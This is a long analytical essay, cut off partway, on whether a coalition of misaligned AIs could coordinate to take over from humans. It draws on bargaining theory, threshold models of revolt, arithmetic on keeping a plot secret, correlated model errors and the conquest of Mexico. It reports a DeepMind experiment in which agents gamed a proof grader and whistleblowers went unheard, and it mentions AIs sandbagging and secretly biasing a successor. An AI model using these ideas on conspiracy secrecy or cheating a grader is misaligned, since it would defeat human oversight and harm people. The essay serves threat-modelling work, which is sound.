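The first AI's preference for the coalition is weaker than it looks, because the calculation assumes that its partners will hand over its tenth after the victory. If the chance that they will cheat it is more than one in six, the lawful share is better even with linear value. An AI that always wants more also has reason to cheat its partners, so the AIs most willing to gamble on a rebellion may be the ones that other AIs should least want as allies.

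The lawful share in this example is extremely generous, since ten AIs with 5% each would own half the world. If humans offered 2% instead, an AI with square-root value would rate the offer at 0.14 and rejoin the coalition. But humans may not have to satisfy all ten, because if a few accepted an offer and exposed the plot, the others' chance of success would fall below 60%.

Models of a single AI leave out most of these considerations. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes that an AI that confronts humans always succeeds, with a one-off loss from the resources it uses and the damage it suffers. It treats an aligned AI as one for which that loss far exceeds any possible gain. These assumptions may suit what Carlsmith calls an easy takeover, but not a takeover in which the AI needs nine partners.

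### How one missing rebel can stop a revolt

The ten partners in the last example decided together. In a revolt, people usually decide one after another, and each watches how many have already joined. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by giving each person a threshold, the proportion of the group that must already have joined before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called an instigator, will riot alone. A cautious person might have a threshold of 80 or 90%.

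Suppose each of 100 AIs will rebel once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one AI at each. The AI with threshold 0 rebels on its own. The AI with threshold 1 then joins it, followed by the AI with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If one AI's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still rebels, but every other AI is waiting for at least two rebels, so the revolt ends there. The average threshold rises by only a hundredth of a point, but the number of rebels falls from 100 to 1. If instead the AI with threshold 50 moved to 51, the revolt would stop at 50 rebels. That might be enough to do catastrophic damage without winning, which would be a major advantage but not a decisive one.

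A failed revolt is therefore poor evidence that the remaining AIs are loyal. All 99 of them might have been willing to rebel if one more had gone first. A successful revolt also doesn't prove that most of the rebels were eager. An inspector who measured the AIs' average willingness to rebel would learn very little about what the group would do.

These results come from evenly spread thresholds, with exactly one AI at each step. If twenty AIs had a threshold of 1, losing one would make no difference. Copies of one model might all have the same threshold, and would then either all hold back or all move together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds something similar in an evolutionary model. A lineage whose members choose independently can settle on a mixture of aligned and self-directed instances, but if all its members have to act alike, either all of them are aligned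 or none are.

The model also assumes that every AI can see how many others have joined, that thresholds stay fixed and that rebels don't drop out. Humans could interfere with each of these conditions, for example by hiding a small rebellion from other AIs or shutting down an instigator before others follow it. But in a chaotic war, AIs might overestimate the number of rebels and join too soon.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) describes another kind of threshold, the size below which a population of collaborating agents doesn't take off. In its account, a larger population is more capable, and the extra capability helps it add more agents by starting new instances or recruiting existing systems. A coalition would thus have to survive a vulnerable early period, when it has few members and little to offer a new one.

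### Bargains that nobody can rely on

An AI that accepts a lawful share relies on humans to keep providing it, just as a coalition member relies on its partners. Both face the commitment problem described earlier, which Fearon's paper analyses in detail.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to AIs and humans in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He imagines two sides dividing a pot of resources. If each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect to get 40% of the pot by fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than that. Some such split always exists as long as the two sides agree about their chances. The earlier objection that AIs would gain more from trade than from war rests on this reasoning.

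#### When surprise pays

Fearon identifies several situations in which no such bargain can last. One arises when the side that attacks first has a better chance of winning. Let *F* be a side's chance of winning if it strikes first, *S* its chance if it strikes second, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to the two sides, as shares of the pot. No peaceful split is stable if

F − S > a + b.

Suppose that whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, and that each side loses 10% of what is at stake by fighting. A side that can strike first expects to get 70 − 10 = 60%, so it won't settle for less. If both sides can strike first, no peaceful split will satisfy them, because they can't both have 60%.

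Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of striking first, they did not think that attacking was best whatever else happened. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage of surprise leaves fewer bargains that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle. The same caution applies to the example of the two allied AIs, in which attacking was always the better choice.

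#### When one side is rising

A bargain can also fail because one side is becoming stronger and cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks now if

w × P₂ − P₁ > c × (1 − w)².

P₁ is the rising side's chance of winning a war today, and P₂ is its chance from the next period on. The weight *w* is how much the next period matters compared with the present one, and *c* is the declining side's losses from fighting, divided by what the whole prize yields in one period.

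Suppose *w* is 0.9 and humans are the declining side. If the AIs' chance of winning rises from 20% to 22%, the left side of the inequality is slightly below zero, so humans keep the peace however low the cost of war. If it rises from 20% to 80%, the left side is 0.52 and the right side is only a hundredth of *c*, so humans would attack unless the war cost them more than the prize is worth.

In this model the declining side fights because it expects to have to accept a much worse peace later, not because it expects an attack. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other or is especially greedy. The result assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good and that nobody can enforce a promise.

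Goldstein thinks AIs could produce such a jump in power. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and the systems may help improve their successors. Humans might attack before this happened, or the AIs might expect them to and strike first. He adds that some possible deals would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would make AIs weaker, and letting AIs improve themselves would make them stronger, so each side has reason to refuse the deal that hurts it.

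Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are really commitment problems. If two parties could not divide control of an off-switch, for example, they could toss a coin for it, but the loser would still have to hand it over.

Humans and AIs may also disagree about who would win a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war to learn from. Each side may also bluff. A war could be hard to limit, too. Human armies can spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose, but AIs may have nothing similar to protect.

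Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different AIs, because he thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. This is doubtful for a loose coalition, because a single AI that makes a deal with humans only has to restrain itself, while a coalition needs some way to stop each member from breaking the deal. Humans might settle with nine AIs and still be at war with the tenth.

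If one AI in a coalition is improving much faster than the others, it cannot credibly promise to respect an equal split after victory, so its partners may want to attack it while they still can. Victory can make this worse by removing the enemy that held the coalition together. The Spanish conquerors of Peru, for example, fought a civil war over what they had won.

### Ways to make a promise believable

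Some remedies for human–AI conflict could also hold a coalition of AIs together if the AIs used them with each other. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength if this saves it from an attack. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A fast-improving AI could likewise transfer computing power to partners that are improving more slowly. This works only if the AI gives away what makes it strong. If its advantage came from a better algorithm, giving its partners spare chips would do little to reassure them.

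Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AIs property rights and a role in democratic institutions. He also considers giving AIs their own territory, possibly in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. He recommends building AIs with a wide range of designs, because AIs that think in very different ways may find it harder to act together. He uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people could overpower one man with six bullets but fail if they cannot coordinate.

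The proposed AI government could hold its members to a peace treaty with humans, but also to a war plan. Giving AIs different designs would make a conspiracy harder, but it might also make it harder for humans to find one representative to bargain with.

#### Readable source code

AIs might be able to build trust in a way people can't, by showing each other their source code instead of just stating their intentions. Suppose each of the two allies runs a program that waits if the other's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Neither can gain by switching to a treacherous program, because the other would read the new code and attack. Both therefore wait, even though they play the game only once and no one enforces an agreement between them.

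This works for short programs that both sides can fully understand. A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read its plans from them the way one can read a short program. An AI would also need proof that the code its partner showed it was the code actually running, and that no other copy was running elsewhere. Better tools for inspecting AI models would make such promises more credible. They would also help humans find out which AIs were planning a rebellion, if humans had the tools first.

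#### A jointly built successor

Two AIs that cannot trust each other could build a third that both trust. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, includes such a bargain in the version where the race to build AI continues. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, settle their rivalry by jointly designing a successor that will pursue a compromise between their goals. Neither then has to rely on the other's good faith, because the successor enforces the deal.

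The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has a closer race, with two American companies only a month behind the leader. It too ends with a powerful AI, called Consensus-1, that enforces a treaty. According to a commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, one AI could use no more than 25% of the resources of space and another no more than 50%, robotic police would enforce the limits, and the rest would be distributed through human institutions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that humans would not really be in charge of such an enforcer.

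Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the original bargain between the American and Chinese AIs implausible. The American AI is much stronger, so the two would have trouble agreeing on terms. An AI may also worry that its successor will not share its values, and might deliberately do poor work rather than help build its replacement.

The bargain could also fail while the AIs were building the successor. Each could try to make the successor secretly favor its own goals, or attack while the other was handing over its computers. Two AIs that could rule this out would already have solved much of their commitment problem. If they did succeed, the successor would be a unified command, and the loose coalition would have lasted only until the successor replaced it.

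### When AIs side with humans

AIs that cannot trust one another may prefer to help humans against whichever AI is closest to winning. Political scientists call this balancing. If one AI could destroy humanity and all its rivals in a single attack, every other AI would have an urgent reason to stop it, and humans would be useful allies. The next AI to pull ahead would meet the same resistance, and this could go on for a long time. But the AIs would help humans only up to a point. They would probably resist a plan to shut down the electricity grid, because it would disable all of them.

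Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that AIs might block a rival's attempt to exterminate humanity simply because the rival would gain more from it than they would. Wu adds that developing a defence usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate everyone. Neither claim has much evidence, and the second would fail for any technology that favours attack.

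*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes that people organise this kind of resistance in advance through an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs and humans that would restrain any AI trying to seize too much power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Hendrycks also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together against domineering individuals, and that weapons helped by letting a weak person defeat a strong one.

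Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that power and wealth are often very unevenly distributed. The AIs might also turn their new ability to cooperate against humans, which he says would be catastrophic. He wants the group to depend on humans so that it has a reason not to, but admits that people may have little to offer advanced AIs. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one.

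Whether weaker AIs need human allies against the strongest one depends on how power is distributed. Suppose the strongest AI has 40% of all power, two other AIs have 25% and 15%, and humans have 20%. The two weaker AIs have 40% together, so they need human help to outweigh the leader. Now suppose humans have fallen to 5%, the leader has 45%, and the other two AIs have 35% and 15%. The weaker AIs can outweigh the leader without human help, so they no longer have a strategic reason to protect humans. The AIs would still check one another, but humans would no longer play a part in the balance of power, as in Carlsmith's world of click-maximisers.

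Balancing could also work against humans from the start. States and companies run by people currently have far more power than any AI, so if weaker parties tend to unite against the strongest, misaligned AIs would have reason to unite against human institutions first. Humans would be most useful as allies after one AI had become the greatest threat to the others and before the others could contain it without help.

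## How speed and copying change the cost of coordination

A group that acts together has to exchange messages, agree on a plan, check that its members are carrying it out, hide the plan from opponents and divide whatever it wins. All of this takes time and creates risks. AI systems could do some of it with far less time and risk than people can, because they work faster and one system can run as many identical copies. Other difficulties would stay much the same as they are for people, and copying adds a few more.

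A company that doubles its staff has to teach the new employees what the others already know. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes how a copy of an AI can include its memory as well as its program, so a new instance can start with everything the old one has experienced. Instances of one model can also pool what they learn later, by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights.

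### Exchanging messages

If 1,000 agents all talk to each other directly, the number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500.

Doubling a group from 1,000 to 2,000 agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to just under two million. A shared message board needs only one link per agent, so the number of links doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000.

For 1,000 workers to each talk to all the others would take about half a million conversations, so large human organisations use managers instead. If every manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 111 managers, and an order from the top passes through two layers of them before it reaches a worker. Each layer adds delay and loses some detail. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could manage with fewer layers, since an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

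Even with a board, the 1,000 agents do 999,000 readings in total if each posts one message and reads everyone else's. Current models can take in several books in seconds, so they can handle far more reading than people can. But Genewein and colleagues expect communication to become a greater burden on AI groups as they grow, if their resources stay the same.

A board does not settle disagreements either. If 500 agents want to act today and 500 want to wait a year, a board lets them all learn of the split sooner. They will still need a vote, a leader or a bargain, and the losing side will need some reason to go along with the result. A board also puts the whole plan in one place, where a single informer can read it.

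*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment in which easy communication both helped and hindered a scheme. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 71 hard mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running the same model, and told them to collaborate but not to cheat. The agents had a public board, direct messages and a shared library of accepted proofs.

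According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. Others learned the trick from their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had claimed the remaining 34 problems. But honest agents also discovered the fake proofs through the library, and they warned the rest on the board and by direct message. Cutting the agents off from one another would have made the cheating harder to notice.

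### Agreeing on a plan and checking on each other

Copies with the same goals and the same information should disagree little. Each can also predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. Agents from different developers have to negotiate, but they could do so quickly. At 50 times human speed, which is within Amodei's range, a negotiation that takes people ten weeks would take less than a day and a half.

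Speed doesn't remove a conflict of interest or solve the commitment problem, though. If two AIs want the same data centre and neither trusts the other to keep a deal, negotiating faster may only mean they find out sooner that they can't agree.

Some groups of AI systems might hardly need a plan. Genewein and colleagues describe markets in which prices and auctions coordinate huge numbers of AI agents, each following its own incentives. They also describe fully automated corporations, whose goals might differ from those of the agents inside them. A market can coordinate production without anyone agreeing on an overall aim. But a secret attack on human institutions would be difficult to organise through public prices, so markets are more relevant to the gradual loss of human control than to a revolt.

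Human organisations get harder to monitor as they grow. Wu, drawing on Bostrom, points out that members of a large group can hide selfish behaviour more easily, and that colleagues may help conceal it if they benefit too. Wu argues that an AI avoids this problem if all its parts share its goals, since no part gains from betraying the whole. That may hold for one AI directing its own copies, but we can infer little from it about a loose coalition, whose members have different goals.

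Even copies would have to do some checking, because a developer might have retrained one of them or might be writing messages in its name. Faster agents could question each other more often, but they still couldn't confirm that a factory had finished a batch of robots until the work was done.

### Keeping a secret

The number of members matters most for secrecy, because any member might inform. Suppose a plan has 1,000 members, each with a 0.1% chance of informing, and one informer would ruin it. The chance that it stays secret depends on how many separate decisions the members make.

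| Who decides | Calculation | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members, each independently | 0.999^1,000 | about 37% |
| Ten lineages of 100 copies, each lineage deciding as one | 0.999^10 | about 99% |
| 1,000 copies that all decide alike | 0.999 | 99.9% |

In every row, the expected number of informers is one. If members decide independently, one or two will often inform. Copies that all decide alike will almost always produce no informers, but in one case in a thousand all 1,000 will inform.

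The middle row assumes that all ten lineages are equally reliable. If one of them had a 20% chance of informing instead of 0.1%, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 99% to about 79%. A coalition of several lineages is therefore about as likely to keep a secret as its least reliable member, and the others may not know which member that is.

A plan is also harder to keep secret the longer it takes. If each of 1,000 members independently has a 0.1% chance of informing in any given month, the plan has only a 14% chance of staying secret for two months. Faster agents might finish sooner, giving outsiders less time to find out. But if members reconsider whether to inform at each new step or message, working faster only fits the same number of decisions into less time.

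### Do copies decide alike?

The 99.9% figure assumes that copies of one model all make the same choice. This is plausible if they receive the same information, although models usually choose their words with some randomness. In a real takeover attempt, the copies would have different information, since one might be managing a warehouse while another answered questions for a police force.

The copies in the DeepMind experiment made different choices. The Next Web reports that 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, 5% joined in after first refusing, 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed the flaw. So 24 of the 38 agents that noticed it reported it. If each member of a conspiracy had that chance of informing and decided independently, a secret shared by three members would stay secret about 5% of the time.

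The researchers gave each agent its own mathematical persona and workspace, and the agents' experiences then made them differ more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the study's account of agents that turned to cheating after rivals repeatedly beat their genuine proofs with fake ones. Another agent saw that nobody was punishing the cheats and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Other agents saw the same fakes and refused to keep working.

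This is good evidence that copies can disagree about whether to break a rule, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would disagree about a takeover plot. Whoever submitted an accepted proof first kept the credit, so the cheats were taking problems away from the honest agents, which gave the honest agents a self-interested reason to complain. Copies might object less to a plan that benefited all of them, and more to one that harmed people.

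The complaints had no effect during the experiment, because nobody was reading the channel the agents used to reach the organisers. The arithmetic above assumes instead that one informer is enough to stop a plan. If people dismissed the first report and acted only on a second, a plan with 1,000 independent members would survive about 74% of the time instead of 37%. A coalition could therefore tolerate some disloyalty if humans were slow to believe informers.

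### What sameness costs

Copies of a model share its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Suppose every model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that its opponents can find and use to disable it. A force of copies of one model has a 5% chance of losing everything at once. A coalition of ten unrelated models has a 40% chance of losing at least one member, but almost no chance of losing all ten. The coalition is therefore safer if its plan can succeed without a few members, but more likely to fail if the plan needs all ten.

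Copies also tend to make the same errors, so they are bad at checking their own plans. If one copy overlooks the backup generator at a military base, the others probably will too, and having a thousand of them review the plan won't help much.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Counting developers may therefore overstate how many separate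 lineages a group of models contains.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

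n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Voting doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

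These studies measured mistakes about facts, and models that share those mistakes need not share goals or loyalties. Such similarity could hinder or help a joint takeover. AIs from three companies might all miss the same weakness in a plan or misjudge how an army would respond. But they might also reach the same conclusion about when to act without discussing it, as in Christiano's account of a revolt.

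Sameness can also limit what a group can do. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having specialists, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical AIs can gain beyond the benefits of parallel work. Amodei expects that developers could fine-tune some copies for particular tasks. This would make the group more capable, but each round of retraining would also make its members less alike and so harder to predict.

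### Dividing the gains

If every copy wants the same thing for the world, the copies have no spoils to divide. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't care which of its copies runs the factory. A thousand such copies could skip the bargaining that a thousand people would need, and none would have to worry about being cheated after the victory.

This changes if each copy wants power for itself. An equal split among 1,000 selfish copies would give each one 0.1% of the winnings, the same as it would among 1,000 strangers. Because they are copies, one that was considering betrayal would also have good reason to expect that the others were considering it.

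Speed doesn't increase the amount to be divided, and it could make a division less stable. A member improving faster than the rest might overtake them within days of signing an agreement, before they noticed.

### Would a mixed group collude?

Copies of the same system seem to coordinate most easily, so a coalition of different systems should find it harder. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made this argument in detail. In a section of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he disputes the common belief that highly capable AIs would inevitably collude against humans.

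In Drexler's view, collusion becomes harder as systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some of those roles set them against each other. He lists conditions that make it easier:

- there are few systems, and they are similar
- they can communicate freely
- they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do
- they all know that these conditions hold
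- the scheme can survive a few defectors.

Reversing any of these conditions makes collusion harder. For example, a system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it can't reward another system for covering up a mistake last week. Drexler thinks developers have a practical reason to build varied, specialised systems anyway, since such systems give better answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, was not persuaded. He thought it arrogant to expect a human arrangement to stop twenty systems far more intelligent than humans from finding a way to cooperate if they could all do better that way than by betraying one another. Each could work out what kinds of minds the others might have, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Humans would be left out because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to take part.

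AIs would not need similar goals to cooperate against humans. Suppose two AIs with unrelated goals expect humans to switch both of them off. Each would rather get rid of the humans and toss a coin for control of the world, since a 50% chance of control is better than none. Only AIs with almost exactly opposed goals would prefer to be switched off together.

Drexler and Yudkowsky partly agree about collusion. Drexler claims that it is avoidable under suitable conditions. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could prove this false, and that some groups of superintelligences would include a defector. He also found it plausible that relatively weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but doubted this would help for long, because stronger ones might follow within months.

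Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable, but his argument is only partly reassuring about a joint takeover because it mainly concerns systems that answer questions under conditions their developers choose. Agents working throughout the economy would be numerous and varied, which would make collusion harder. But many would also communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see the results of one another's work, which would make it easier. Developers who wanted useful agents might be reluctant to remove these abilities.

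Yudkowsky's reply relies on AIs predicting each other accurately, which is easiest for copies and hardest for the varied systems Drexler has in mind. Agreeing on terms is also easier than keeping to them, and the two AIs that agreed to toss a coin would still face the commitment problem.

### Where speed helps and where it doesn't

Speed helps most when the work is thinking and talking. If a government needs three days to understand an attack and agree on a response, AIs running at 50 times human speed have the equivalent of 150 days to plan their next move. They could renegotiate an alliance several times while officials were still briefing the cabinet. The directors of the English East India Company, by contrast, waited months for a letter to reach India.

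A group of AIs could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a developer could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new computers.

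Physical work limits how much of this speed a coalition can use. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks to plan and 40 weeks to build. At 50 times human speed, the planning takes a day or two, but the whole project still takes just over 40 weeks. Thinking a thousand times faster would save at most another day or two. To go much faster, the AIs would have to shorten the construction, perhaps with better designs or more factories working at once.

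Some steps are hard to speed up even that way. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions run at their own rates, and that moving and shaping matter takes time and energy. AIs could simulate some experiments, but not precisely enough to replace tests on, for example, new organisms or whole economies. A coalition designing a new weapon might have thousands of good ideas in an afternoon and then wait months to learn which worked.

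The AIs would also need electricity, chips and repairs. Wu estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, used more than 164,000 watts, while a human player's brain uses about 20. That comparison is old, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task now falls at least fourfold a year. But until robots can repair cooling systems and deliver electrical transformers, AIs will depend on people to do that work, and those people can refuse.

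Human decisions can also slow a coalition. An AI that needs a building permit, a bank's approval or a general's signature has to wait for it, unless it can forge it or do without. Legislators might restrict AI after an early accident, although Genewein and colleagues note that military and economic competition could discourage them from doing so.

A coalition gains most from slow institutions if it can finish before they respond. In the DeepMind experiment, the problems ran out before any human read a complaint. But governments and companies would have their own fast AIs, and could authorise some of them to respond without waiting for a meeting. The coalition's speed advantage would then depend on whether those AIs were loyal.

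The amount of physical work left would matter at least as much. A coalition that had to build its own power stations and robot factories would spend months or years on work that people could see and interrupt. In Christiano's scenario, AIs already run the factories and data centres, so people would have done most of the slow work for them. The AIs would mostly have to plan and communicate, which they can do very quickly.

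## Conquistadors and their allies in Mexico and Peru

In the early sixteenth century, Spanish adventurers overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest states in the Americas. They came in companies of a few hundred men with no common commander in the Americas, and some companies fought each other over the spoils. Most of the people on their side were indigenous and had their own aims. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that an AI takeover would need less strength and less unity than many people assume. He said he was not a historian, and historians describe the conquests rather differently.

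### How an expedition worked

The conquistadors did not belong to a royal army. *Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013) describes them as armed entrepreneurs who found their own investors and recruits. The king put money into a few expeditions, but a leader's only royal support was usually a license to invade and conquer a territory. If he survived and succeeded, he had a good chance of becoming its governor.

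In 1536 Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada took charge of about 800 Spaniards for an expedition into what is now Colombia. His men worked for a share of the future plunder instead of wages. Only he and 196 others survived the journey to the highlands.

The Crown took a fifth of any treasure. In Mexico, the commander, Hernán Cortés, took another fifth, leaving roughly 60% for everyone else, according to Vocelka's review *Vitus Huber, Beute und Conquista*. Horsemen generally received more than foot soldiers, and a commander could reward merit. When dividing silver in Peru in March 1534, Francisco Pizarro gave extra shares to the men who seemed to deserve them, according to the historian Hugh Thomas, quoted in Financial History (2016).

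The conquistadors' first reward was treasure, but the lasting one was an encomienda, the right to demand tribute and labour from the people of a district. *The successful conqueror* (2018) includes a 1536 letter in which Melchor Verdugo, a conquistador in Peru, told his mother that he had "eight or ten thousand vassals".

*The conqueror-governor* (2018) describes two ways for a leader to obtain a governorship. A leader whose venture was well planned and financed might agree terms with the Crown before he left. One who had only a licence from the governor of a nearby colony had to apply to the Crown afterwards. Pizarro had an agreement with the Crown, but Cortés did not, so Cortés had reason to present the king with a finished conquest, and the governor who had sent him had reason to stop him.

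On the scale of command set out earlier, each company was under one commander, but the companies were rivals who all hoped for favours from the same king.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, three cities in the Valley of Mexico, ran the Aztec Empire. They collected tribute from many other cities but mostly left local rulers in place.

Cortés sailed from Cuba in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had commissioned the expedition and then tried to remove him from command, but Cortés left anyway. On the Mexican coast his men founded a town, whose council gave him new authority in the king's name. A surviving petition to that council carries the signatures and marks of 346 members of the expedition (Huber and Schwaller 2025, *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*), so the company had more or less voted to defy the governor.

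In September Cortés entered Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans and their Otomi allies first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, as the archaeologist David Carballo describes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace.

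The following spring Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez, presumably hoping to use one group of Spaniards against the other. But Cortés marched to the coast with part of his company, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors, which left him with a larger army than before.

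Meanwhile, the men Cortés had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged along with his men. Moctezuma died, though Spanish and indigenous accounts disagree about who killed him. The Spaniards then fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

The Spaniards retreated to Tlaxcala, and their alliance with the Tlaxcalans could have ended there. The Spaniards were few, and many were wounded. Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans peace, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept. The others stayed in the alliance, probably because they had little reason to trust an old enemy they had just helped attack.

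During the next year the allies won over or defeated the cities around the lake. Tetzcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, split, and some of its leading families allied with Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. Thirteen small ships that the Spaniards and their allies had built for the lake helped cut off the city's supplies. The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered on 13 August.

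### Whose war was it?

Kokotajlo, who relied on Wikipedia, puts about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies at the final assault. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press, Matthew Restall also counts about 1,000 Spaniards at the end and says they made up less than 1% of the attackers. That implies at least 99,000 others, which is consistent with all but the low end of Kokotajlo's range.

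The number of Spaniards is uncertain too. Restall writes that the defenders captured 68 of them, roughly a tenth of the company, in one battle in late June, so there may have been only about 700 then. Nobody made a reliable count of the allies, but they probably outnumbered the Spaniards by about a hundred to one.

The popular story that a few hundred Spaniards toppled an empire on their own comes partly from how conquistadors applied for rewards. Each wrote the king a report on his own services, called a *probanza de mérito* (proof of merit), and had a strong incentive to exaggerate his deeds and leave out his allies. In Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Carballo says the familiar version is "really just Spanish men aggrandizing their own story".

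The allies also wrote to win favours. A Tlaxcalan history prepared for King Philip II shows local people giving Cortés turkeys at the place where, according to other sources, they fought him. An Otomi map from the same region shows Spanish horsemen cutting off people's heads. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, the Tlaxcalans also claimed to have saved Cortés's life during the siege.

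Restall points out that most of the besiegers were Nahuas, who spoke the Aztecs' language, and that most of these Nahuas had been subjects of the empire. A review of one of his books, published on the history site Not Even Past, describes the siege as a war among Nahua factions that Cortés's captains did not control. Huber warns against taking this correction too far, because stressing the allies' part can shift the blame for colonisation from the Spaniards to the people they colonised, and because the word "war" leaves out the three centuries of Spanish presence that followed.

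The war against the Aztec Empire was mainly a war among indigenous states, judged by who did the fighting. But Tlaxcala had resisted the empire for decades without defeating it, and the Spaniards brought horses, steel, cannon and ships. They also spent two years spreading violence through Mexico, which Restall thinks created the disruption that led to the siege of Tenochtitlan. The rebels may have found it easier to join a coalition that included a newcomer than one led by a neighbour they had fought for generations.

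The coalition was loose. After the defeat in late June, tens of thousands of allies went home to Tetzcoco, Chalco, Cholula and dozens of other towns. They returned in July, once hunger and disease had weakened the defenders and the remaining attackers had pushed them into one district of the city. This roughly fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join a revolt when it seems to be succeeding, except that these rebels could also drop out and come back. The coalition survived mass desertion because most deserters didn't change sides and the starving defenders could not take advantage of their absence.

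### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one and had a more powerful central government. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, fought a civil war over the throne.

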